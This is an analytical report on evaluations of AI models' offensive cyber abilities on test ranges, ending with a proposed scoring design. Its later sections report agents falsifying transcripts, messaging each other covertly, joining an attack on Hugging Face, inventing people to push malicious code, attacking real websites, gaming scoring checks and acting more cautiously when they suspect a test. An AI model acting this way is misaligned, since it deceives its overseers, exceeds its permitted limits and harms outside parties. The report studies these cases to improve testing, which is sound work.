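The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested models with adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges, with realistic network layouts and defensive tools. However, the first of its ranges that a model completed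 from start to finish had no defensive tools.

### The Last Ones

That range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database and groups the steps into nine milestones. The model gets the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing.

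The model has to complete the steps of the attack itself, and the main result is the number it completes. In a MITRE detection test, by contrast, the operators always carry out the whole attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs raise Mythos Preview's average. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the completion rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

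The results also depend on how long the testers let a model work. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so some of its failed attempts might have succeeded with a higher one. AISI tested some older models with only 10 million tokens. It plots steps completed against tokens used, so readers can compare models at the same number of tokens.

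Counting steps can also explain a failure. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a second AISI range that includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary IT systems, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

The Last Ones range had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once given access to them.

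Other models soon caught up. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Meserole (2026) said that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex AISI range, which he did not name. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers support. He also warned that many models now score too highly on public cyber tests for the results to distinguish between them. AISI had made a similar point in April about ranges without defences, and planned new ones with monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

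In another exercise, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times across an existing range and a new one to compare them. Some of the agents acted outside the test.

### The Zero Energy network

AISI published the results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

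According to Zorz's account of AISI's technical report, the network has three separate Windows environments, one each for the company's general business, administrators and research. Administrators work from a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic and runs endpoint protection software.

Each model started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but the model had no login for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research environment's Windows systems and prove it by recovering the password hash of the built-in administrator account. AISI gave the models this objective and no further guidance.

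| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's claim of success in "every completed run" excludes this run, much as MITRE marks a sub-step Not Applicable after a technical fault. Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate only to 92%.

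GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but at the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could be as low as 78%. Its results still differ strikingly from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The five hours in the headline of one press report, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), was the time of the fastest run. The median run took about three times as long.

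AISI also observed that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, tested those hypotheses with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and interpreted it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. All three models were OpenAI's, but AISI expects to test other developers' models too.

### How much Zero Energy's limits matter

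Zero Energy included endpoint protection, but AISI did not measure detection. The protection ran automatically, with no human or AI responders to act on its alerts. A model could succeed even if it set off alerts.

The successful runs were slow by the standards of incident response. If analysts had noticed GPT-6.2 Astra within 42 minutes, the average detection time in MITRE's 2024 managed-services round, they would have had more than 14 hours left to respond in a median run, but the test can't show whether they would have noticed it.

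AISI also turned off virtualization-based security, a Windows protection that isolates sensitive processes from the rest of the system, because it worked poorly on the range's virtual machines. That disabled Credential Guard, a feature that protects login secrets in memory, and may have made passwords easier for the models to steal.

The computers lacked the security updates released since September 2026. This probably doesn't make the test much less realistic, because many companies install updates late. But the result can't show whether the same attacks would work on a fully updated network.

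The most awkward limit was the range's misconfigured router, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected services and domain controllers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The cloud account in MITRE's 2025 test network had offered a similar shortcut.

AISI had accidentally left part of a route into the network open, although it had not planted one. This weakens the evidence that the models can break in from outside. It weakens the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same faulty router and still failed.

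The network was also small and had no cloud services for managing logins, no real users and no old, half-forgotten systems. Most real companies have all three, but it is hard to say which way these differences biased the result. Old systems often contain weaknesses that an intruder can use, and real users' activity can hide an intruder, but a larger network takes longer to explore.

Recovering an administrator's password hash is a serious breach, but the models did not have to find valuable research, copy it out of the network or stay hidden afterwards, so the test leaves open whether they could.

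AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test shows what the models can do but not what a member of the public could get them to do. A skilled attacker might also get better results than AISI, which noted that bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve performance.

Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the two Astra models can move through a well-configured, unmonitored network on their own, but much weaker evidence that they could do so against alert defenders.

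### Booz Allen's ranking of 18 models

AISI tested three models from one company. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, compared nine American and nine Chinese models on a different network. Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, with no prepared tools or supporting software.

The models tried to break into a defended company network and gain full administrative control, both with and without a stolen employee login. Booz Allen divided the intrusion into seven stages and gave each model an intrusion score based on how far it got. A separate score measured how well each model found vulnerabilities in software without seeing the source code. Booz Allen averages the two into an overall score it calls the Cyber Weapon Index.

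These seven of the 18 results show how the scores relate:

| Rank | Model | Vulnerability score | Intrusion score | Stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Objective | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Objective | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Lateral movement | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Objective | 38 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Objective | 37 |
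| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Credential access | 36 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Initial access | 13 |

Booz Allen's main finding was that only Claude Mythos could carry out a full intrusion, but its table lists four models as reaching the objective. The two are compatible because Mythos was the only model to take over the network without a stolen login. The other three presumably succeeded only when they had one. Stolen logins are common in real attacks, so "one in 18" may understate the risk.

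The intrusion scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 got no further than stealing credentials but scored higher than GLM-5.2, which took over the network. A likely explanation is that the score reflects both conditions and repeated runs, while the table shows only the furthest stage each model reached. A model that finished once could therefore score lower than one that reliably got halfway. Booz Allen repeated every test but doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't check how reliable each model was.

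The vulnerability tests support AISI's decision not to plant a weakness in Zero Energy, because planted flaws can make models look more alike than they are. American and Chinese models scored close to the maximum on a flaw that Booz Allen had planted in a small program, but only Anthropic's most advanced models identified a real flaw in a large software library.

Booz Allen published the ranking on 2 September 2026 and updated it a week later, but it was soon out of date. By 28 October the index covered 30 models, and Booz Allen (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had taken first place after gaining full control in every attempt under both conditions. The highest intrusion score for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70.

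The October update also shows that a low score can have more than one cause. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks, and Booz Allen didn't have the special access needed to lift the restriction, so the results don't show whether either model could have broken in. AISI avoided this problem by testing models with their safeguards off.

### What a harness does to the ranking

Booz Allen first tested the models without supporting software to measure what each could do alone. It then gave Claude Sonnet, which had ranked 15th, an attack harness, software that connects a model to tools, tracks what it has tried and helps it recover from mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reported that Sonnet then matched the leader, Claude Mythos. Booz Allen wrote more cautiously that Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos, and published no score for Sonnet with the harness.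 It described the software needed to close such gaps as relatively simple and inexpensive.

A ranking of models tested alone shows which can do the most without help, but it is a poor guide to which are dangerous, because an attacker can add a harness. Anyone who dismissed Claude Sonnet for ranking 15th would have badly underestimated it. MITRE's totals have a similar weakness when vendors enter different combinations of products.

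Booz Allen reported the effect for only one model, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a harness makes all models equal. Claude Mythos might have regained its lead with the same harness. The company also said it doesn't yet know what Chinese or openly available models could do with a harness built to suit them.

Models can also rank differently when each gets the same budget rather than the same number of attempts. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, said in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) that cheaper models can overtake the leading ones because users can afford to give them more time. XBOW mainly tested attacks on web applications, so the effect may be different for long intrusions.

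Results also depend on how agents work together. Johnson also describes an experiment in which Anthropic had teams of agents search 15 software projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21, while a coordinated group found 266 using about four times as many tokens.

### Stealth and active defenders

Booz Allen's network recorded much of what a defender would need to see. The company checked the models' progress against network traffic, security logs and intrusion-detection sensors, so a model couldn't earn points by claiming a success it had not achieved. But Booz Allen used these records only to establish how far each model got. It did not publish how often or how early the sensors raised an alert, though it may already have the data to measure this.

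Booz Allen also gave some models a task that required stealth. OpenAI's general model refused, while a version tuned for cybersecurity work complied. Booz Allen presents this as a finding about safeguards and doesn't say whether the tuned version stayed hidden.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by an outside evaluator, comes closer to measuring detection because it gives a separate score for evasion, the skill of getting past security tools unnoticed:

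| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra was better than the older model at breaking in but practically no better at evading detection. If this pattern holds in longer attacks, a test that counts only successful intrusions could overstate how much more dangerous the newer model is to a company with good monitoring. But these scores come from short, separate challenges, so they don't show whether either model would escape notice during a long intrusion.

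Irregular's results also show how much the gap between two models can depend on the difficulty of the test. The models were only six points apart in its network attack challenges, but in Zero Energy one always succeeded and the other always failed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. "Hardened" probably meant different things in the two tests, and Zero Energy had a faulty router and a disabled Windows protection.

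Tests with an active defender are rarer, and the published figures come from companies that promote their own defensive technology. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes an automated defender that closed network ports and changed rules during AI attacks. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. This measures how well the defence stopped the attack, but not whether it could tell an attacker from an employee, because closing enough ports stops both.

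Booz Allen (2026) said that defences that deceive AI attackers about what is on the network had an even larger effect, cutting the attackers' success by more than 95%. The figure comes from a press release introducing a product that uses this approach, which doesn't give the success rate without the defences, the number of attacks or the models involved. The cut would leave fewer than one attack in 20 succeeding if all of them had succeeded before, but fewer than one in 100 if only a fifth had.

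## What changes when an AI agent replaces the script

MITRE's operators follow a written list of actions and keep going whatever the product does. An AI agent gets a goal and chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. A test with an agent can therefore uncover undocumented attacks, but its results are much harder to compare and interpret.

### Runs that differ

In the 2025 round, MITRE's Mustang Panda attacker used curl to upload stolen files, whichever product was being tested. An agent might never use curl, and the same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Successful runs can also differ greatly. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy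 cost about $50, less than a third of the median.

This variation would be a fault in a MITRE round, because products would face different attacks. In an AI intrusion test, it is part of what the tester wants to measure, since a model that gets in every time is more dangerous than one that gets in occasionally, but it also makes the defence's performance harder to judge.

In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026), AI agents attacked two practice networks while another AI agent defended them. One attacker collected user names from the alerts in the network's own monitoring system. If a defence misses an action like this and no other run includes it, the tester can't tell whether the defence always misses it or missed it only that once. Results for other actions under the same ATT&CK technique are a poor substitute, as MITRE's very different results for archiving in 2020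 and 2022 showed.

An agent's actions are also hard to count. Another agent guessed passwords more than 50,000 times. A defence that flagged 50,000 guesses but missed one data theft would have a detection rate of 99.998% if each guess counted separately, but 50% if all the guesses counted as one action. MITRE divides its attack into sub-steps beforehand, so every product is scored on nearly the same number of sub-steps. A tester using agents needs a rule for grouping actions, preferably one written before seeing the results.

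### Labelling the actions afterwards

MITRE's evaluators know which technique they intended at each sub-step. After an agent's run, somebody has to go through the logs, decide which commands mattered and work out what each was for.

Balassone and colleagues used the same model that had carried out the attack to turn both agents' logs into a timeline with ATT&CK labels. A human then checked each timeline against the raw logs and corrected mistakes. A reviewer who starts from a finished timeline will probably spot a wrong label more easily than an action the model left out.

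The agent's own account of what it did may also be false. In July 2026, agents in a test of OpenAI's models found a way to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small in scale. The labels should therefore be based on records that the agent can't change, such as network traffic captured on a separate machine.

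Long runs make analyzing the results even harder. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as "often-unreliable".

### An attacker that reacts

MITRE's operators have prepared alternatives in case their own tools fail, but they don't look for a way around the product. When the product blocks them in a protection test, they start the next segment. An agent can retry, look for another route or give up.

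One of Balassone and colleagues' agents found that the defender had closed off the domain controller. The agent connected through another computer that still had access and stole the password hashes of all 26 accounts. It also found a plaintext password that the defender had accidentally left behind while securing the workstations. A script written before the test could not have included that password.

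But agents don't always adapt well. On the second practice network, which had much stricter barriers between its parts, they ended up repeating the same scans. Two of the models in Booz Allen's tests refused to attack at all.

An attacker's ability to adapt can change which product looks better. Suppose an intruder on an employee's laptop can reach a file server either by stealing an administrator's password from the laptop's memory or by using one left in an old file on a shared drive. Product A stops the first route 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Product B stops each route 70% of the time. The scripted attack uses only the first route.

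| Attacker | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| Script that steals the password from memory | 10% | 30% |
| Agent that picks one route at random | 45% | 30% |
| Agent that tries memory first, then the shared drive | 82% | 51% |

The third attacker fails only if the product stops both routes. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, for product A and 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, for product B. Product A would rank first in a scripted test, although B is the better defence against either agent. A vendor that tuned its product for the scripted route could unknowingly widen the gap between the product's test result and its protection against agents.

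The calculation assumes that the two blocks are independent and that nobody responds to the first one. If analysts noticed the first block and removed the intruder half the time, the last attacker's success rate would fall to 46% against A and about 41% against B. An alert is more useful against an attacker that can try again, provided somebody acts on it in time. In a test range without responders, an agent can learn from a block, but an alert does not affect it.

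Attackers can also adapt before an intrusion starts. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes criminals using AI agents to test malware against endpoint products.

### What a model may already know

Vendors in the product rounds could prepare because they knew or could guess the adversary. An AI model playing the attacker may have a similar advantage, because MITRE's public attack plans may be in its training data. ATT&CK Evaluations' *APT29* sets out the attack from the 2019 round command by command, and its open-source licence lets anyone copy it.

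No published study appears to have tested whether models remember these plans or perform better because of them. The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of test, ExploitBench, which measures how well models exploit software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version that OpenAI had rebuilt using flaws from the previous three months. Familiarity with the older flaws could explain some of the drop. OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark because the original no longer separated strong models, so the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

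A model that has learned how APT29 works from a MITRE plan isn't cheating, because human attackers can read the same plan. But it would have an unfair advantage if it had memorised where the passwords are in the test network. This is mainly a risk for testers who reuse the networks that MITRE publishes with its newer plans. They could check for memorisation by running the model on the published network and on a copy with different passwords, machine names and routes. If the model does much worse on the copy, it was probably relying on memory.

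AISI's own ranges, which Ghanem described in 2025, largely avoid this problem. But a private range stays unfamiliar only while its details stay private, so it is harder to publish results as openly as MITRE does.

The comparison with vendors has limits. MITRE can keep the adversary secret, as it did for the managed services, but a tester can't make a model forget what it learned in training. A model's familiarity with the test makes the attacker look stronger, whereas a vendor's preparation makes the defence look stronger. That familiarity could also distort a comparison between models, because a newer model may have trained on a plan that MITRE published after the older model's training ended. Nobody benefits from a model having memorised the answers, whereas a vendor's customers benefit if it improves its product for the test.

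An agent's beliefs about how it will be scored can also affect its behaviour. The agents METR studied had read the published paper about ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on. They concluded that a successful answer would count only if their transcripts showed they had used the intended flaw. METR understood that OpenAI had not set up this check, but the agents spent a great deal of effort trying to defeat it.

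A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Claude Opus 4.6, which attacked both of Balassone and colleagues' networks, sometimes reasoned about whether it was being evaluated and then behaved more cautiously, according to an Anthropic report cited by Upstox. Anthropic called the effect moderate and didn't think it hid any important problems. In an intrusion test, such caution could make a model seem less dangerous than it is.

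An AI agent can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Because the instructions misdescribed the environment, these tests are weak evidence of how the models would act if they knew the targets were real.

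### Keeping the agent inside the test

A script contains only commands that somebody wrote, so testers can check beforehand which systems it will touch. They can't do this with an agent. In 2026, agents in several tests acted on real systems unrelated to their tasks.

In the largest known case, which METR investigated, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and intended to keep them isolated from each other. Some had tasks that were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through the system they used to download software packages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

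AISI had its own incident the same month. The *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs that compared AISI's two ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

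AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think the task was impossible within the permitted limits, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases that Anthropic considered much less severe than its earlier incidents. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

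Poor containment can also spoil the results. One of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. A later agent's success might therefore have depended on an earlier agent's work, even though AISI had meant the runs to be separate. When MITRE repeats a script, the steps stay the same whatever the first run left behind.

Disconnecting the range from the internet is the obvious precaution, but agents would then need another source of tools, such as a local store of software packages. Each run would need its own copy of the store, because OpenAI's agents used a shared store of this kind to communicate.

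AISI is instead adding finer controls on network access, as well as monitoring that can block actions during a run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar safeguard, which detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If the safeguard ends a run early, the tester doesn't know whether the intrusion would have succeeded, so the run shouldn't count as a successful defence.

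### Replaying a script as a control

An AI intrusion test is supposed to hold the defence constant, but the defence can change during the test. Vendors update their products over the internet, and some products gradually learn what is normal on a network. The attacker can also change the defence, as one of Balassone and colleagues' agents did when it altered the settings of the network's monitoring software.

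A fixed script can reveal such changes. Suppose a tester replays 20 scripted actions before the first agent starts, and the defence flags 16 of them. After a week of agent runs, the tester replays the script. If the defence flags the same 16 actions, it probably hasn't changed much. If it flags only 11, something has changed, and the tester shouldn't compare agents from the start of the week with agents from the end. Replaying the script twice at the beginning would show how much the result varies by itself.

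A careful tester would run the second replay both on the network as the last agent left it and on a freshly restored copy. Replaying the script on the used network can show whether the agent damaged the sensors. Restoring the network would remove that damage, so any difference from the first replay would more likely come from an update to the product.

MITRE's public plans are well suited to use as a control. No model chooses the actions in a control run, so it doesn't matter if AI models have read the plans. But a product may have rules for a well-known MITRE attack, and it could keep flagging that attack perfectly while its other detections got worse. A mixture of public and private actions would therefore make a better control.

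The same script could test the people or models that label the agents' actions. The tester knows the correct labels for a scripted attack, so they can give the labellers the logs without the plan and count the mistakes. If the labellers misidentify 15 of 90 sub-steps in an orderly scripted attack, the tester can have little confidence in their labels for an agent's less orderly one.

This kind of control covers only the actions in its script. If a vendor changed a rule for cloud accounts during the test and the script included no cloud activity, both replays would look the same.

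### Agents that imitate a named group

One compromise between a script and a free agent is to let the agent choose its actions but ask it to behave like a particular group of attackers. MITRE's CALDERA software already automates imitation by planning the stages of an attack that follow a break-in, though most later tools have carried out fixed procedures.

Balassone and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on ATT&CK's pages for five hacking groups, including APT29, which MITRE had emulated in 2019, and APT44, also known as Sandworm. Each group's agent attacked an enterprise network and a military network twice, once against a defender running the same model and once against a defender running a smaller one. All ten attacks on the enterprise network succeeded, while the military network's defenders held off the attackers or reached a stalemate.

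The researchers then checked how many of the techniques used on the enterprise network appeared in ATT&CK's profile of the group:

| Group imitated | Techniques in the group's profile | Computers taken, same-model defender | Computers taken, smaller defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 33 of 41 (80%) | 3 | 6 |
| APT28 | 32 of 45 (71%) | 6 | 12 |
| APT41 | 27 of 42 (64%) | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 | 25 of 42 (60%) | 2 | 10 |
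| Lazarus | 21 of 38 (55%) | 8 | 10 |

The researchers considered this close enough that someone could mistake the agents for the real groups. The figures are hard to interpret because the agents had a group to imitate in all 20 runs, which leaves no baseline for comparison. Any intruder on a Windows network is likely to scan for machines, steal passwords and log in elsewhere, and ATT&CK lists these techniques for many groups, so an agent with no instructions about APT29 might also have scored well against that group's profile.

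Other findings suggest that the imitation was fairly shallow. All five agents started by scanning the network and guessing passwords, whereas the attack in MITRE's APT29 script starts when a user opens a disguised file. The researchers also found no custom malware, encrypted control channels or efforts to destroy evidence. MITRE's developers wrote imitation malware for the 2025 round, so on this point the script was much closer to a real group than the agents were.

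The agents also departed from their profiles when an easier method was available. In eight of the ten attacks on the enterprise network, they took over Velociraptor, a tool the defenders used to manage computers, and controlled other machines through it. None of the five profiles includes this method. With the Lazarus profile, the agent used Velociraptor to take over the whole domain in 84 minutes, and the defending agent that ran the same model never noticed.

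The takeover of Velociraptor failed as a test of fidelity to a named group, but it was probably the experiment's most useful result for a company that uses such a tool, because a script based on reports about these groups would not have included it. The agents had some help, though. The network's monitoring tools came with passwords already set, and defenders who had not changed them left an easy way in.

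The differences between the groups in the table may also be due to chance, because each combination of group, network and defender had only one run. Most of the researchers worked for Alias Robotics, which developed both the software that ran the agents and the smaller defending model, so an independent replication would be valuable.

A tester could block every technique outside the profile. The attacks would then be easier to compare, but the agent would lose much of its ability to find another route, which was the reason for using an agent. SE Labs' PIVOT programme, which Poireault described, uses human hackers instead. People can adapt to a product's response and are easier to keep within agreed limits, but they work more slowly and may also vary from one test to the next.

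A more promising combination is to have an unscripted agent look for a way through the network, then turn a successful route into a script. The tester can replay that script against several defences, so that each faces the same actions. If MITRE's staff had found the Velociraptor route this way, they could have labelled its sub-steps and tested every product on it. Some routes won't replay cleanly because they depend on a password or a mistake that existed only in the original run. The script also still can't react when a product blocks it.

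## A design for scoring and reporting AI intrusions on a monitored network

No published standard covers tests in which an AI agent attacks a network while the testers record what the defence detects. This section proposes one. It borrows some parts of MITRE's evaluations, changes others and adds a main measure, the share of runs in which the agent reaches its goal without the defence flagging any of its actions.

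Suppose a testing institute wants to know whether a new model could steal a research database from a company that uses an ordinary EDR product. The institute builds a small company network with simulated employees and installs the product. In each run, the model starts on one employee's laptop, with that employee's login, and has to copy the database to a server outside the network.

### What existing standards settle

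The nearest standard on the security side comes from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testing companies. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires testers to send vendors a plan at least five business days before a test begins. The plan must include the test method, the scoring method and the products' configurations. It should also include each computer's patch level and whether it is a virtual machine. After the test, testers must publish the product versions, who paid for the test and how they obtained the products.

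These rules cover much of the procedure but not how to score a detection. AMTSO states that complying with them does not ensure accurate results.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Under the checklist, a report should state the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. They wrote it for question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology but thought it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The checklist has no entry for whether a defender noticed the model, because question-and-answer tests have no defender.

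Official guidance on AI agents is at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST took comments on draft testing practices until the end of March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) put forward research on how reliably agents perform. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published its own best practices in July 2026 but left out tests of agents, partly because they raise extra questions about harnesses and how to isolate the test.

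### Where each part comes from

| Part of the design | Origin | Difference from MITRE's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Published configuration | Altered | Complete, and public before the first run |
| Default and tuned versions of the defence | New | MITRE tests one initial setup per vendor |
| Changes after the first results | Altered | A separate series of runs, where MITRE marks single detections |
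| Technique labels | Altered | Added after each run, with the ATT&CK version |
| Detection categories | Borrowed | The five labels of the 2020 to 2023 rounds |
| Alert before or after the goal | New | MITRE's script has no goal that the attacker can fail to reach |
| Actionable alerts | Altered | From the managed-services round, with a time limit |
| Harmless activity | Altered | Far more of it, including whole days without an attack |
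| Silent success rate | New | No equivalent |
| Publication by step | Altered | Sensitive details come out later |

### Fixing the defence

Before the first run, the tester records every product setting in a file and publishes it with the test plan. The file should be detailed enough for another tester to rebuild the defence. Some of MITRE's configuration pages are too brief for this.

The first version of the defence is a copy bought through a normal reseller and installed according to the vendor's standard instructions. For the second, the vendor's engineers get two days to tune the product while the simulated employees work. The engineers are not told which model will attack or what it will try to steal. The tester publishes every difference between the two versions. The tuned version may include only settings and rules that an ordinary customer could get. AMTSO uses the term "golden sample"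 for a product that is built to do well in tests and not distributed to customers, and it requires participating vendors to disclose such differences.

The default version of the product shows what a company without specialists would have, and the tuned version shows what the product can do with expert help. The difference between their results shows how much that help matters.

Nobody may change either version in response to the agent's attacks. AMTSO similarly bars vendors from revising a product with the specific intent of affecting a test, but it allows routine updates. Those updates limit how far testers can keep the defence unchanged. Many products depend on servers that the vendor controls, and AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2018) warns that testers can't "freeze" them.

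The tester can reduce the problem by alternating default and tuned runs, so that an update partway through would affect both about equally. If all the default runs came first, an update before the tuned runs could look like an effect of the tuning. The same applies to comparing two models. Replaying a fixed script at the start and end of testing would show whether an update had changed much.

After the first series, the vendor can study the logs and change whatever it likes. The tester then runs a new series, including new days of harmless activity, and reports it under a separate heading. The harmless days would show whether a new rule also flags ordinary work.

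### Running the agent

The testers give the agent a goal and limits, tell it that defenders are monitoring the network, and instruct it to avoid detection. Without that last instruction, the agent would have no reason to try to hide, so the test would measure how often it escaped notice by chance.

The agent succeeds when a random string from the database arrives on the outside server, so every successful run has an exact finishing time. This condition also requires more of the agent than Zero Energy did.

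Each run ends after 100 million tokens or 48 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, according to Zorz, so a similar model would usually have enough tokens to finish. The slower GPT-6 Astra might sometimes run out of time. Any limit will affect the success rate, so the report should state the limit next to the result.

The product may block the agent, as it would on a customer's network, and the agent may try another route. But nobody responds to alerts. As in MITRE's detection tests, the attack continues so the tester can see what else the product flags. The tester can then judge from the timing of the alerts whether a defender could have intervened.

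The network has no connection to the real internet, and a separate machine records all traffic. The report should give the number of times the agent acted outside the permitted network, even if that number is zero. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported that AISI discovered its July 2026 incident after noticing unusual data transfers leaving its systems. A tester who checks only whether the agent reached its goal could miss such behaviour.

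### Labelling actions and detections

Before the first run, the tester writes a rule for grouping an agent's commands into actions. One workable rule is to count commands as one action if they use the same technique against the same target for the same purpose. Fifty thousand password guesses at one login page would then count as one action.

Two people independently label each action with an ATT&CK technique, using records that the agent could not have altered. They also record the catalogue version, because MITRE keeps revising it. Version 18, from October 2025, had 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for enterprise networks. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) sorts the changes into new, revised, revoked, deprecated and deleted entries. Without the version number, a reader comparing tests from different years could mistake a change in the catalogue for a change in the models' behaviour.

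The tester should publish how often the two graders agreed. McCaslin and colleagues ask for this whenever humans grade a test. If a model does the grading, they want to know whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models.

Each action is then labeled with the best detection the product made of it: None, Telemetry, General, Tactic or Technique. MITRE dropped Telemetry in 2024, but the category is useful here because it calls for a different fix than None. If the product recorded the password theft without flagging it, a new rule may be enough. If it recorded nothing, the company needs another source of data.

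Reporting only the best detection of an action can hide a delay. Suppose the product issues a vague General alert at two o'clock, the agent copies the database at four, and a detailed Technique alert follows at five. Technique is the correct label for the action, but the defender had only the vague alert while the theft could still be prevented. The tester therefore records the time and content of every alert, not just the best one.

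An alert counts as actionable if it meets three conditions:

- It names the computer or account that the agent is using.
- It appears in the list that analysts see by default.
- It arrives at least an hour before the agent reaches its goal.

The choice of an hour is a judgement. Providers in MITRE's 2024 managed-services round took 42 minutes on average to alert the customer, which would leave 18 minutes to cut off the computer. A company might need less time if it has its own night shift, or until morning if it doesn't, so the tester should also publish the number of minutes between each alert and the goal.

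An alert can meet all three conditions and still look like a routine mistake. A check that takes more work would be to mix the alerts with others from days without an attack and give them to analysts who don't know which came from the attack. If the analysts would not have isolated the right computer, the alert was not actionable in practice.

### Harmless activity

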